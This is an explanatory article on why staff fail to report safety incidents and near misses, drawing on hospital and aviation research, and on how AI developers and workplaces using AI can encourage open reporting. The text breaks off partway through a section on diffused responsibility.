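# Why safety errors go unreported, and how organisations and AI developers can build open reporting cultures

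## What is a safety report, and what has to happen for it to prevent harm?

A safety report is a message from someone who has seen an error or a danger at work to someone who may be able to do something about it. Airlines, railways, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and hospitals all run systems to collect these messages, on the reasoning that the people closest to the work tend to see trouble first. A report prevents harm only if several people complete a series of steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

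PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a US government-funded patient safety website, describes an everyday case. In a shared hospital room, a nurse mistakenly hands one man's pills to the other patient, who notices they aren't his and tells the nurse instead of taking them. The nurse then gives them to the right man. Nobody is harmed, but a confused patient might have swallowed them.

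### From noticing to feedback

Somebody has to notice the problem, and here the second patient did. If he had taken the pills without looking, the mix-up might have gone unnoticed. In aviation, flight recorders flag an aircraft that breaks its altitude limits. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) points out that the recorders cannot always show why it happened, so the explanation has to come from further enquiry or from the crew's own confidential reports. Hospitals have much less automatic data and depend more on what people see.

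The nurse then has to recognise the mix-up as something to report. Surgical teams count their instruments and sponges so that nothing stays inside the patient, and sometimes the numbers do not match. Participants in *Safety Culture and Human Factors in Foreign Object Management in Surgery*, an Irish study, said that once the team has found the missing object or the counting mistake, it is common to file no report, because staff do not think of what happened as a near miss. Uncertainty of this kind turns up again and again in the research. Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, reviewed 110 articles on why health workers do or do not report, and counted 31 mentions of confusion over what qualifies as an adverse event or a near miss. (Their counts show how often a barrier came up in the literature,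 which is only a rough guide to how much it deters people.)

A nurse who does recognise the problem may still just correct the pills and carry on with the round. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a Chinese study, nurses strongly preferred fixing such problems on the spot and did not always report them afterwards. The patient gets the right medicine, but the cause of the mix-up remains for the next patient. Other people don't report problems because they fear blame, expect nothing to change or think reporting is a colleague's job.

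People who are willing to report a problem also need a way to do it. Archer and colleagues found that the most common complaints about reporting systems were the time a report takes and the complexity of the process. Some staff also could not easily get to a computer with the form on it. Reporting might fail at this stage because someone leaves a form half-finished, or mentions a problem in the corridor and nobody writes it down.

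The report also has to reach someone with the authority to change how the ward works, and that person has to understand it. According to WHO, one large hospital in the English Midlands collects 30,000 reports a year, so many that staff may have no time to analyse them. Most airlines also collect many reports, but they commit enough people and money to investigate most incidents.

Sometimes an organisation receives a warning and explains it away. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran an internal stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, sales of bonds at a loss set off the run that brought the bank down. Kroll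 and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern is not enough to prevent such an outcome, and that the organisation must have agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive instead of debating it afresh each time.

Action comes last and takes several steps. In WHO's scheme, staff assess the report, investigate the causes, identify what is wrong with the system and write an action plan before the organisation can prevent future harm. For the swapped pills, a good response might be a change in how nurses match medicines to patients before handing them over. A memo telling everyone to take more care would be easier but would probably do less. The foreword to the guidance describes new guidelines, one-off training and alerts as relatively weak ways of changing what people do.

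The nurse should also hear what came of the report. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes such feedback as rare, and it was rare in one of the two hospital divisions that *Incident reporting systems* compares. People who never hear back have little reason to think that anyone read their report, so they are less likely to file another. Charles Billings, who started NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation, was once asked whether pilots report so readily because they are themselves at risk in the air. He instead credited their interest in safety and their belief that the system was a way of using reports to improve it, "rather than simply a means of counting failures".

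Because a report needs all of these steps, modest losses at each one multiply. If each of six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, just over half of all problems would end in action and feedback. At eight times in ten it would be about a quarter. (Real steps are not independent: a ward that ignores reports will probably soon receive fewer of them.)

In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at one Chinese hospital. Of these, 1,551 said they had seen at least one near miss in the past year, but only 478 of that group had formally reported any. The figures count nurses, not events, so a nurse who saw ten near misses and reported one counts as having reported.

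### Errors, incidents, near misses and concerns

People who work on safety do not all define its terms the same way. An error is a wrong act, or a failure to do the right thing, that leads to a bad outcome or could easily have done so. An incident is an event that caused or could have caused harm. Most errors that matter produce incidents, but an incident can happen without an error. PSNet cites a patient who had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries. The doctors had good reason to do the procedure and did it in the standard way, but it probably still caused the stroke.

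A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. WHO defines it more narrowly, as an incident that did not reach the patient. In WHO's example of a near miss, someone connects the wrong unit of blood to a patient's line, but a member of staff catches it before the transfusion starts. If the blood goes in but happens to be compatible, it is a "no harm incident", and if the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. The original mistake can be identical in all three cases. The wider definition also counts the compatible transfusion as a near miss, and it is easier to use outside hospitals, where there may be no patient. A hospital that uses the wider definition will record more near misses than one that uses WHO's, even if the two give exactly the same care.

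A safety concern is a belief that something could cause harm, even if it has not done so yet and nobody has broken a rule. A pharmacist who thinks two drugs come in boxes that look too alike has a safety concern, though nobody has picked up the wrong box. A form with fields for what happened, when and to whom is not well suited to reporting this concern.

### Filing a report, speaking up and whistleblowing

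Routine incident reporting means filing an account through the system the organisation provides. In American hospitals, the report may go to the nursing unit's managers, the hospital's safety leaders or its risk managers, whose work includes spotting events that could lead to a lawsuit. The people who file reports often made the mistake themselves, so they risk self-incrimination, and Seferian and colleagues note that reports do sometimes lead to discipline. Aviation has reduced that risk by having airline pilots report in confidence to NASA, which does not employ them. Pilots who report promptly can also gain limited immunity for non-criminal offences.

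Speaking up means raising a concern directly with a colleague or manager, often while there is still time to stop the harm, as when a nurse questions a surgeon before the first cut. Because the listener is in the room and may be senior, the speaker risks a rebuke, a damaged working relationship or a poor appraisal. Speaking up is the fastest way to protect the patient, but it usually leaves no record for others to learn from.

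Staff who readily speak up may not file formal reports, and vice versa. In the survey by Li and colleagues, nurses who felt comfortable speaking up were not clearly more likely to have filed a formal report after adjusting for other factors. Filing was most closely associated with how well nurses thought the reporting system worked. Each increase of one standard deviation in that rating was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of having reported. We can't tell from a single questionnaire which came first, and nurses may have rated the system more highly because they had already used it to report.

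Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal line of management. The recipient may be inside the organisation, such as a board member or an ethics office, or outside it, such as a regulator, a legislature or a journalist. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, reported externally in 2021 when she testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls. Whistleblowers face the greatest risk of retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion or exclusion. The law protects some of them, in some places and for some kinds of disclosure.

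Two conditions affect how freely people use any of these routes. The first is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished or having it held against them. It can differ from team to team, even between two wards on the same corridor. Seferian and colleagues came close to measuring it by asking nurses whether staff on their unit would speak up freely and whether they felt their mistakes were held against them.

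Just culture is a policy of punishing reckless or deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason counted it among the four elements of a good safety culture, alongside reporting, flexibility and learning. A hospital can adopt such a policy quickly, but its nurses may still not believe it. People also disagree about where to draw the line between honest mistakes and recklessness.

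### Why organisations want to hear about near misses

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, studied reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries outside medicine and made the case for studying near misses, events in which a failure could have caused harm but did not. They argue that near misses and accidents arise from the same patterns of causes and differ in whether something or someone catches the failure in time. Near misses are also 3 to 300 times as common, so an organisation can study many of them instead of waiting for a disaster. Because no one was injured, there is less fear of being sued. Investigators who do not know of a terrible outcome are less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a mistake as obvious once its result is known. They can also see how people recovered, which is often impossible with an accident.

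For example, the VA National Center for Patient Safety, which serves the US hospitals for military veterans, gives "close calls" the same scrutiny as events that injured someone.

Even thousands of reports about small slips will do little to prevent rare disasters if the two have different causes. Seferian and colleagues observe that many hospital reports describe similar, lower-risk problems, while staff under-report the higher-risk ones. Other industries deal with this by being more selective. In a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, which WHO reproduces, they ask for reports of incidents that are serious, specific or surprising, while health care tends to ask for reports of everything and to celebrate a rising total.

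Archer and colleagues found that health workers are less likely to report an incident when the patient suffered little or no harm. The reports that would be most useful, by Barach and Small's argument, are therefore among those staff are least likely to file.

### Two questions about AI

AI adds two groups of people who might report, and their positions differ greatly. The first is staff at the companies that build AI systems, above all the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An engineer there may see a model behave dangerously in a test, or may think the company is about to release it too soon. Often this is a safety concern and not yet an incident, and the manager who hears it may have a launch date to meet. Kroll and colleagues describe AI organisations whose targets reward releases and growth, and whose safety reviewers have no power to stop a launch.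 They also recall that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". This anecdote about a social media company cannot establish how AI laboratories treat bad news, but it illustrates a culture in which an engineer's concern would get no further than the first manager.

The second group is everyone who uses AI at work. A nurse, a lawyer or a clerk may or may not notice a wrong answer, and usually knows little about how the system produced it. The report may need to go to the employer who bought the system or to the company that made it, and the user may have no way to contact that company. The user may also be blamed. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to catch the error. When an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across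 a road in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, though the automated system had also failed to recognise her. A worker who reports an AI system's mistake may therefore also be reporting their own failure to spot it sooner.

An AI developer needs reports from both its staff and its users, because each group knows things the other doesn't. Engineers see test results and launch decisions that are hidden from users, who run into failures the tests didn't cover. Even if its staff speak freely, a developer might never hear that its chatbot recommended the wrong drug on a hospital ward.

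## How much goes unreported, and how can anyone tell?

A hospital that receives 40 incident reports in a month cannot tell from them whether another 10 incidents went unreported or another 1,000. To find out, someone has to look for incidents in a different way and check how many of those were also reported. This comparison gives the capture rate, which is the share of all incidents that are reported.

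### Comparing reports with patients' records

One way to look for unreported errors is to have nurses or doctors search the records of discharged patients for signs that their care harmed them. Reading every page takes a long time, so reviewers often use a trigger tool, a list of clues that call for a closer look. An order for an antidote, for instance, may mean somebody gave the patient too much of a drug.

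The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) used record review to estimate how often hospital care harmed patients nationwide on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65. It randomly sampled 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. After a first screening, doctors examined 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. In 2010 the office estimated from these events that 27 percent of Medicare patients in hospital were harmed. Half of them had temporary harm that needed treatment, while the rest had a longer stay, a permanent disability or treatment to keep them alive, or died.

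For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. It received answers on 293 events from 189 hospitals. All of these hospitals had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only 40 of the events, or about 14 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 18 percent).

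Staff were not clearly more likely to report the more serious events, and reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. The kind of event seems to have mattered more. Staff reported all five falls that caused an injury, but none of the 24 cases of a patient getting too much fluid through a drip. A fall happens at one moment, whereas fluid builds up over hours and may look like part of the illness. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported every event of the types they commonly report, the capture rate would have been 38 percent.

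The true reporting rate could be somewhat higher than 14 percent, because the office asked about events two years old, and some hospitals may have lost the paperwork or withheld it for fear of being sued. The other 86 percent were also not all mistakes, because the reviewers counted harm from good care too. The study did not cover near misses. If someone swaps two patients' pills and corrects the mistake before either patient swallows one, there may be nothing in the notes for a reviewer to find.

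A smaller study found an even lower rate. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. Reviewers with a trigger tool found 354 events. A government agency's automated safety indicators picked up 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4. According to American Medical News (2011), the reviewers found 14 patients who had needed life-saving treatment and 4 who had died, and the voluntary systems contained none of those 18 cases.

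Accounts of the study differ over the total. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* gives 393 events for all three methods combined. That is the sum of the three counts (354 + 35 + 4), so either no event was found by two methods or some events were counted twice. AHRQ PSNet describes the 393 as the events that experts found by reading the charts in detail. The voluntary systems captured about 1 percent of events on any of these readings.

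The trigger tool probably does not explain the gap between 1 percent and 14 percent, since HHS OIG's nurses used a modified version of it. But HHS OIG counted an event as reported if it appeared in any incident reporting system, and 132 of its 189 hospitals also had specialised systems, such as those for infections or drug errors. Classen and colleagues looked at only three hospitals, so local habits could make a large difference.

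### Has reporting improved since then?

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and reviewers found 299 harmful events. Hospitals responded about 266 of these events and had captured 94, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memo by a deputy inspector general (Maxwell, 2025). The office's main report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025), puts the share that hospitals missed at 49 percent. Maxwell writes that the fall from 86 percent suggests improvement.

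Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the office could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent of events. The capture rate was therefore between 35 and 51 percent.

Even the lower figure is well above 14 percent, but the two studies did not count the same thing. The 2012 study counted events captured by incident reporting systems, which rely on staff to file reports. The 2025 study also counted events captured by "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals found 54 percent of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40 percent by monitoring patients in real time. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists incident reporting after both of these. If staff reports accounted for less than 40 percent of the 94 captured events,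 they covered fewer than 38 of the 266, or about 14 percent at most. This calculation is rough and leaves out the unclear events, but it is quite possible that staff were reporting no more than they had ten years earlier, and that hospitals had become better at finding harm without staff reports.

Regulators receive far fewer reports than hospitals do. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (HHS OIG, 2012) estimated that state rules required hospitals to report 12 percent of harmful events, and that hospitals reported 1 percent. Most of the events that hospitals failed to report to the state had never entered their own reporting systems, so they had no internal report to send. In the newer sample, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured. Maxwell found that they had reported 5.

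How often staff report falls depends a lot on the setting. Hospital staff reported all five falls in the 2012 study, though that is a tiny sample. But a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of the falls in which Medicare residents suffered a major injury and were hospitalised.

### Watching staff and asking them

Many errors leave no trace in a patient's record, so some researchers follow nurses on their drug rounds, write down what each patient receives and compare it with the doctor's order. Flynn, Barker and colleagues (2002) tested this method alongside chart review and incident reports in *Comparison of methods for detecting medication errors in 36 hospitals and skilled-nursing facilities*. A pharmacist confirmed 457 errors in 2,556 doses. Observers had detected 300 of them and chart reviewers 17, while incident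 reports covered only 1.

Most of those errors probably did the patient little harm, and many people would not expect a report about a pill given an hour late. Still, the result suggests that most errors of this kind never reach the records that reviewers study. Hospitals may capture 14 percent of the harm that reviewers can find and a much smaller share of all mistakes. But observation is expensive, staff may take more care when someone is watching, and an observer could wait years to see a rare disaster.

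Anonymous surveys are cheaper, and they let staff describe near misses that nobody wrote down, with less reason to fear the consequences. But surveys usually count people, not incidents, as the survey of Chinese operating-room nurses in the previous section did. *Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals* (Eshetie, Aytenew and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 surveys of Ethiopian health workers and found a reporting rate of about 43 percent, which is roughly the share of staff who say they report. This average doesn't mean very much, because the individual surveys ranged from 12.5 to 90.2 percent. Also, 16 of the 24 were about adverse drug reactions, which can occur without any mistake.

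Surveys are also easy to misread. In Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues' *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* (2021), 77 percent of 208 health workers said they had not filed a medication error report in the past year. That doesn't mean that 77 percent of errors went unreported, because only 21 percent of the workers said they had ever been involved in a medication error. Many of the others may have believed they had nothing to report, though they may also have made errors without noticing or preferred not to admit to them. More than half of the people the researchers approached declined to take part.

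*Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) cites estimates that staff report as few as 1 to 3 percent of incidents in some studies and 40 to 50 percent in the United States. It also says that staff in the United Kingdom report 22 to 39 percent of errors, while Eshetie and colleagues say that 30.7 percent of errors there go unreported. Either the two figures measure different things or someone has mistaken the reported share for the unreported share in one of them.

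### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Both the reporting system and the people checking it can miss an incident. The two-source estimate gives a rough count of the incidents that both missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, putting them back, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Record reviewers find 60 incidents, the reporting system holds 40, and 12 appear in both. The system has therefore captured 12 of the 60 incidents that reviewers found, or 20 percent. If it captured the same share of the incidents that reviewers missed, then its 40 reports are 20 percent of the total, and the total is 200. As a formula:

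N = n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents in each source, and m is the number in both. Here N = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two sources together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 in neither.

The estimate assumes that an incident in one source is no more likely than any other to be in the other source. This often won't be true. A severe incident may be more likely both to prompt a report and to fill several pages of the notes. Suppose there really are 200 incidents, 50 of them severe (these numbers are invented too):

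| | Actual incidents | Reviewers found | Staff reported | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Mild | 150 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 16 |

The reviewers still find 60 incidents and the system still holds 40, but the overlap is now 16, because both sources contain a large share of the severe incidents. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 16 = 150, which is 50 too few, so the estimated capture rate is 27 percent instead of the true 20 percent. Researchers can reduce this error by estimating each level of severity separately. Here, that gives 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 severe incidents and 30 × 20 / 4 = 150 mild ones, which add up to the correct total of 200.

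Other differences can push N too high. If staff mostly report falls and reviewers mostly find infections, few incidents will appear in both sources, and the formula will overestimate the total. The same happens if the descriptions are so vague that nobody can match a report to the right patient. With no overlap at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The calculation also leaves out incidents that neither source could contain, such as a mix-up that a nurse corrects on the spot and tells nobody about.

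### Why a safer unit can file more reports

Few hospitals check their records this way every month, so managers often have only the number of reports to go on. That number depends on three things:

reports = incidents × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

In a hypothetical example, one hospital unit has 100 incidents a year. Its staff notice half of them and report a fifth of those they notice, so the unit files 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 reports. A second unit is safer, with 50 incidents a year, but its staff notice 80 percent of them and report 70 percent of those, so it files 50 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28 reports. A manager who compared only the report counts would think the safer unit was nearly three times as dangerous.

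Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, expected better-run hospital units to have fewer medication errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two hospitals. Staff answered a questionnaire about their unit's leadership and working relationships. Over six months, investigators collected errors from patients' charts and from what staff told them. The units with better leadership and relationships had higher rates of detected errors.

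Edmondson suspected that the investigators heard about more mistakes in the good teams because those teams were more open about them, not because they made more. The questionnaire gave this some support, as detected error rates tended to be higher in units where staff felt that mistakes would not be held against them. She then had a research assistant, who did not know the error rates or the questionnaire results, observe the units and interview their staff. The assistant ranked the units by how openly people could talk about mistakes, and this ranking closely matched their ranking by detected error rate.

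Eight units is a small sample, and one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. Nobody knew how many errors each unit had made, so Edmondson could not show that the open units were as safe as the others, let alone safer. They might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, for example. Her explanation is still plausible, and the assistant's ranking is good evidence for it, because the assistant didn't know the error rates and so could not have adjusted the ranking to fit them.

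### Reading a rise or fall in reports

Suppose the safer of the two imaginary units files 20 reports the following year instead of 28. It may have become safer, with about 36 incidents instead of 50. Or it may have had 50 incidents again while the chance of reporting fell from 0.7 to 0.5, perhaps because a manager disciplined someone who had filed a report. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 study said that their data could be hard to interpret. For instance, more reports of one type of event could mean more events or better reporting.

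To tell whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or just more reporting, a hospital needs a measure that doesn't depend on staff deciding to report. It could have reviewers check a random sample of patient records every year. If reports double while the rate of harm in the records stays the same, staff are probably noticing or reporting more. If both rise, care may be getting worse. The reviewers have to use the same definition of harm each year, and hospitals would need to share a definition to compare their results. According to TechTarget, HHS OIG found that an event one hospital considers reportable may not count at another.

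Without a record review, the pattern of reports offers weaker clues. If near-miss reports rise sharply and reports of serious harm do not, staff have most likely become more willing to report. If reports of every kind drop in the month a hospital introduces a longer form, the form is a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in care.

Even a misleading count of reports gives a minimum number of incidents. A unit with 28 accurate reports of separate incidents had at least 28 incidents, and its managers can investigate each one even without knowing the true total. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that no incidents occurred, since the hospitals in the 2012 study had no incident report for 16 of the 18 most serious events.

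## Why do people who see a problem stay silent?

Fear comes up most often in studies of why health workers don't report incidents. Archer and colleagues reviewed 110 articles and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 of these, the reporting process for 110, and features of the incident, such as how little harm it did, for 92. The rest concerned staff attitudes (89), knowledge (84), the working environment (80), the organisation (76), the team (33) and professional ethics (23).

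These counts are only a rough guide to what causes most silence. Archer and colleagues counted every mention of a barrier, including repeats within the same article. A barrier that stops almost everyone on a ward counts no more than one that stops a single nurse. Also, 72 of the articles were based on questionnaires, and a questionnaire with six questions about fear and one about forgetting will tend to produce more mentions of fear. Archer and colleagues acknowledge that the most frequent barriers may be the ones researchers have studied most.

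### Not recognising an incident

Silence in the strict sense means knowingly withholding a concern, so someone who doesn't recognise a problem isn't being silent. But their managers are just as uninformed. Smit and Peddle describe a study in Jordan in which 47 percent of nurses were not confident about what counts as a medication error.

Other staff see that something went wrong but decide it isn't worth reporting. The most common such reason in Archer and colleagues' count was that the incident caused little harm (40 mentions). Staff also didn't report incidents they thought nobody could have prevented (19 mentions), or that happened so often that everyone already knew about them (18).

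Staff may not report a serious event if the patient recovers. For *Beyond the report* (2026), Beecham, Brady and colleagues analysed 400 incident reports from the maternity service of one UK hospital and interviewed 14 of its clinicians. The interviews suggested that staff under-reported heavy bleeding after birth, particularly when the mother recovered well. Staff were also inconsistent in recording communication problems with patients who spoke little English, partly because they were unsure how to report them, so the hospital could underestimate the danger to those patients.

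### Fear

People who are afraid to report may fear different things. Archer and colleagues found 51 mentions of a general fear of consequences, 30 of fear of being sued, 24 of fear of blame and 22 of fear of being judged. Only 10 were about damage to a career, such as losing a job.

Fear of colleagues' opinions is common outside hospitals too. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, all of whom were taking part-time management classes. Of these, 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Twelve people mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 11 the fear of damaging relationships. Ten thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, and nine feared retaliation or punishment,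 such as losing their job or a promotion. (People could give more than one reason.)

Most of these issues had nothing to do with physical safety. The most common were a colleague's or boss's poor performance, problems with how the organisation worked, and pay. People might take a bigger risk to stop a patient from dying than to complain about their salary.

Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labelled a troublemaker could harm someone even if nobody decides to punish them. Once coworkers see an engineer that way, they may take her next question as an attempt to cause trouble. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions, so she struggles to get the help she needs, and her work and career suffer. This is speculative, as Milliken and colleagues say, but if it is right, neither a rule against dismissing people who report nor a clear policy on which errors the employer punishes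 would remove the fear of reporting.

It is hard to tell how realistic these fears are. In one of the studies Smit and Peddle reviewed, 53 percent of nurses felt reporting an error could embarrass a co-worker, but only 25 percent said colleagues blamed people who made errors. In another, 53 percent said co-workers blamed them when an error occurred.

Fear can also vary between teams in the same company. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback, ask for help and discuss their errors, and teams that did these things tended to perform better. Members' confidence in their team's ability did not predict this behaviour once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. She studied the teams at only one point in time, so she couldn't rule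 out that doing well made them feel safer.

Fear can occasionally lead people to report. Archer and colleagues found 13 mentions of this, mostly about fear of being sued. A nurse might reason that she will be in more trouble if someone later finds out she kept quiet.

### Futility

A man in the entertainment industry told Milliken and colleagues that his bosses were unable to hear him, and asked, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?" He could talk to them, but he didn't expect them to act on what he said.

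Staff who expect reporting to achieve little may have learned this from experience. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of England's National Health Service (NHS), including a survey of 267 hospital staff. Among those who had filed an incident report, only 28 percent said they had received feedback, 33 percent felt the main problem had been resolved, and 60 percent had noticed similar incidents happening again.

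In Beecham and colleagues' interviews, a midwife said she had filled in many reports and often used the space on the form for recommendations, but could not recall a response to any of them. Other staff complained of generic replies such as "we are recruiting", which may well have been true but didn't tell them whether anyone had considered the problem they described. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 studies from seven countries, also lists missing feedback as a barrier.

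Feeling that speaking up is futile is closely related to feeling powerless. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan concluded from a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of health care workers, that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. Milliken and colleagues suggest that silence may in turn strengthen people's sense of futility, until they become apathetic and withdraw. Eight of their 40 interviewees believed that their managers would not respond to any concern.

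### Effort and time

Hospital staff usually have to write reports in between caring for patients. In interviews with Beecham and colleagues, maternity staff described complex forms, trouble logging in and no time set aside for reporting. In one NHS study in Louch and colleagues' review, 52 mental health staff in focus groups named time as the biggest barrier. They were also frustrated at having to copy out information already in other systems.

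A nurse who puts off a report until the end of her shift may forget it. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* (Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues, 2023), 158 of 308 nurses surveyed in 15 Jordanian hospitals agreed that they forgot to report when the ward was busy. Forgetting is different from deciding that a report isn't worth the effort, and a reminder at the end of the shift might be enough to prevent it.

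Effort also affects what people write in the reports they file. Most of the descriptions Beecham and colleagues analysed were short and about tasks, and they often covered the same subjects as the form's compulsory fields, such as documentation and transfers between wards. Staff wrote much less about problems that take longer to explain, such as a junior doctor's difficulty in challenging a senior one. A hospital could receive a report of a delayed transfer without learning that someone had been afraid to ask for it sooner.

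### Deference to rank

In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in Tenerife and 583 people died. According to HuffPost, less experienced crew members were apparently reluctant to contradict the captain of the plane that was taking off.

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 aircrew about times when they could have spoken up about safety. The crew members had stayed silent about half the time. The results varied a great deal by rank, as the following figures show. They come from *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that summarises the study. (A purser is the head of the cabin crew.)

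| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they spoke up, on average | 87% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| **Reasons for staying silent** | | | | |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Futility | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
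| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

In a study of crew at one European airline, who described their own past behaviour, captains spoke up most. Deference to rank could explain that, but not why flight attendants, the most junior group, spoke up about twice as often as first officers or pursers. Only 11 percent of first officers gave the difference in status as a reason for staying silent. They were more worried about their relationship with the captain, who sits next to them for the whole flight. Pursers most often mentioned a conflict between efficiency and safety, perhaps because they have to get the cabin ready on time. The pattern may be different elsewhere.

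People may also defer out of habit, without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies, including interviews at a large corporation and a survey, of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of the way things are done as personal criticism.
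- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

These beliefs helped explain why people stayed silent. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that people sometimes experience their reluctance to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. For example, a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may say nothing because all the readings are normal and it seems wrong to bother a doctor without evidence.

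*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes these beliefs as learned from dealing with authority over time. New employees might therefore bring them from a previous job, or even from school, and keep quiet in front of a manager who has never punished anyone for speaking. Managers also do not always invite openness. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

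### Loyalty to colleagues

Some people stay silent to protect someone else. Eight of the 40 people in Milliken and colleagues' study worried that speaking up would harm another person. One woman said of her boss, whom she liked, "He'll feel like I am snitching on him." Among the aircrew, 24 percent of captains gave the effect on others as a reason for silence. According to the summary, this was because they were concerned about embarrassing the first officer.

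Staff in Beecham et al.'s study often dealt informally with incidents involving colleagues. The reporting system was not anonymous, and staff, especially junior staff, left out bullying and personal conflicts because they feared making things worse. The 400 written reports therefore contained little about how staff treated each other, although interviewees considered it important. Loyalty is hard to separate from fear here, because someone who reports a colleague usually has to keep working with them.

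In the Jordanian survey, 149 of the 308 nurses agreed that if they discussed a case with the person involved, nothing else needed to be done. Talking privately is often kinder than filing a report and may well stop that person from repeating the mistake. But suppose five nurses each speak privately to a different colleague who has misread the same confusing label. All five colleagues may be more careful afterwards, but nobody learns that the label is the problem.

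### Assuming that someone else has reported it

When several people see the same problem, each may leave it to the others. Archer and colleagues found 15 mentions of staff who did not feel personally responsible for reporting, including some who thought it was a teammate's job. In the Jordanian survey, 142 of the 308 nurses agreed that they didn't know who was responsible for making a report. Beecham and colleagues found that this uncertainty sometimes led to duplicate reports and sometimes to none.

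If each of n people reports a problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

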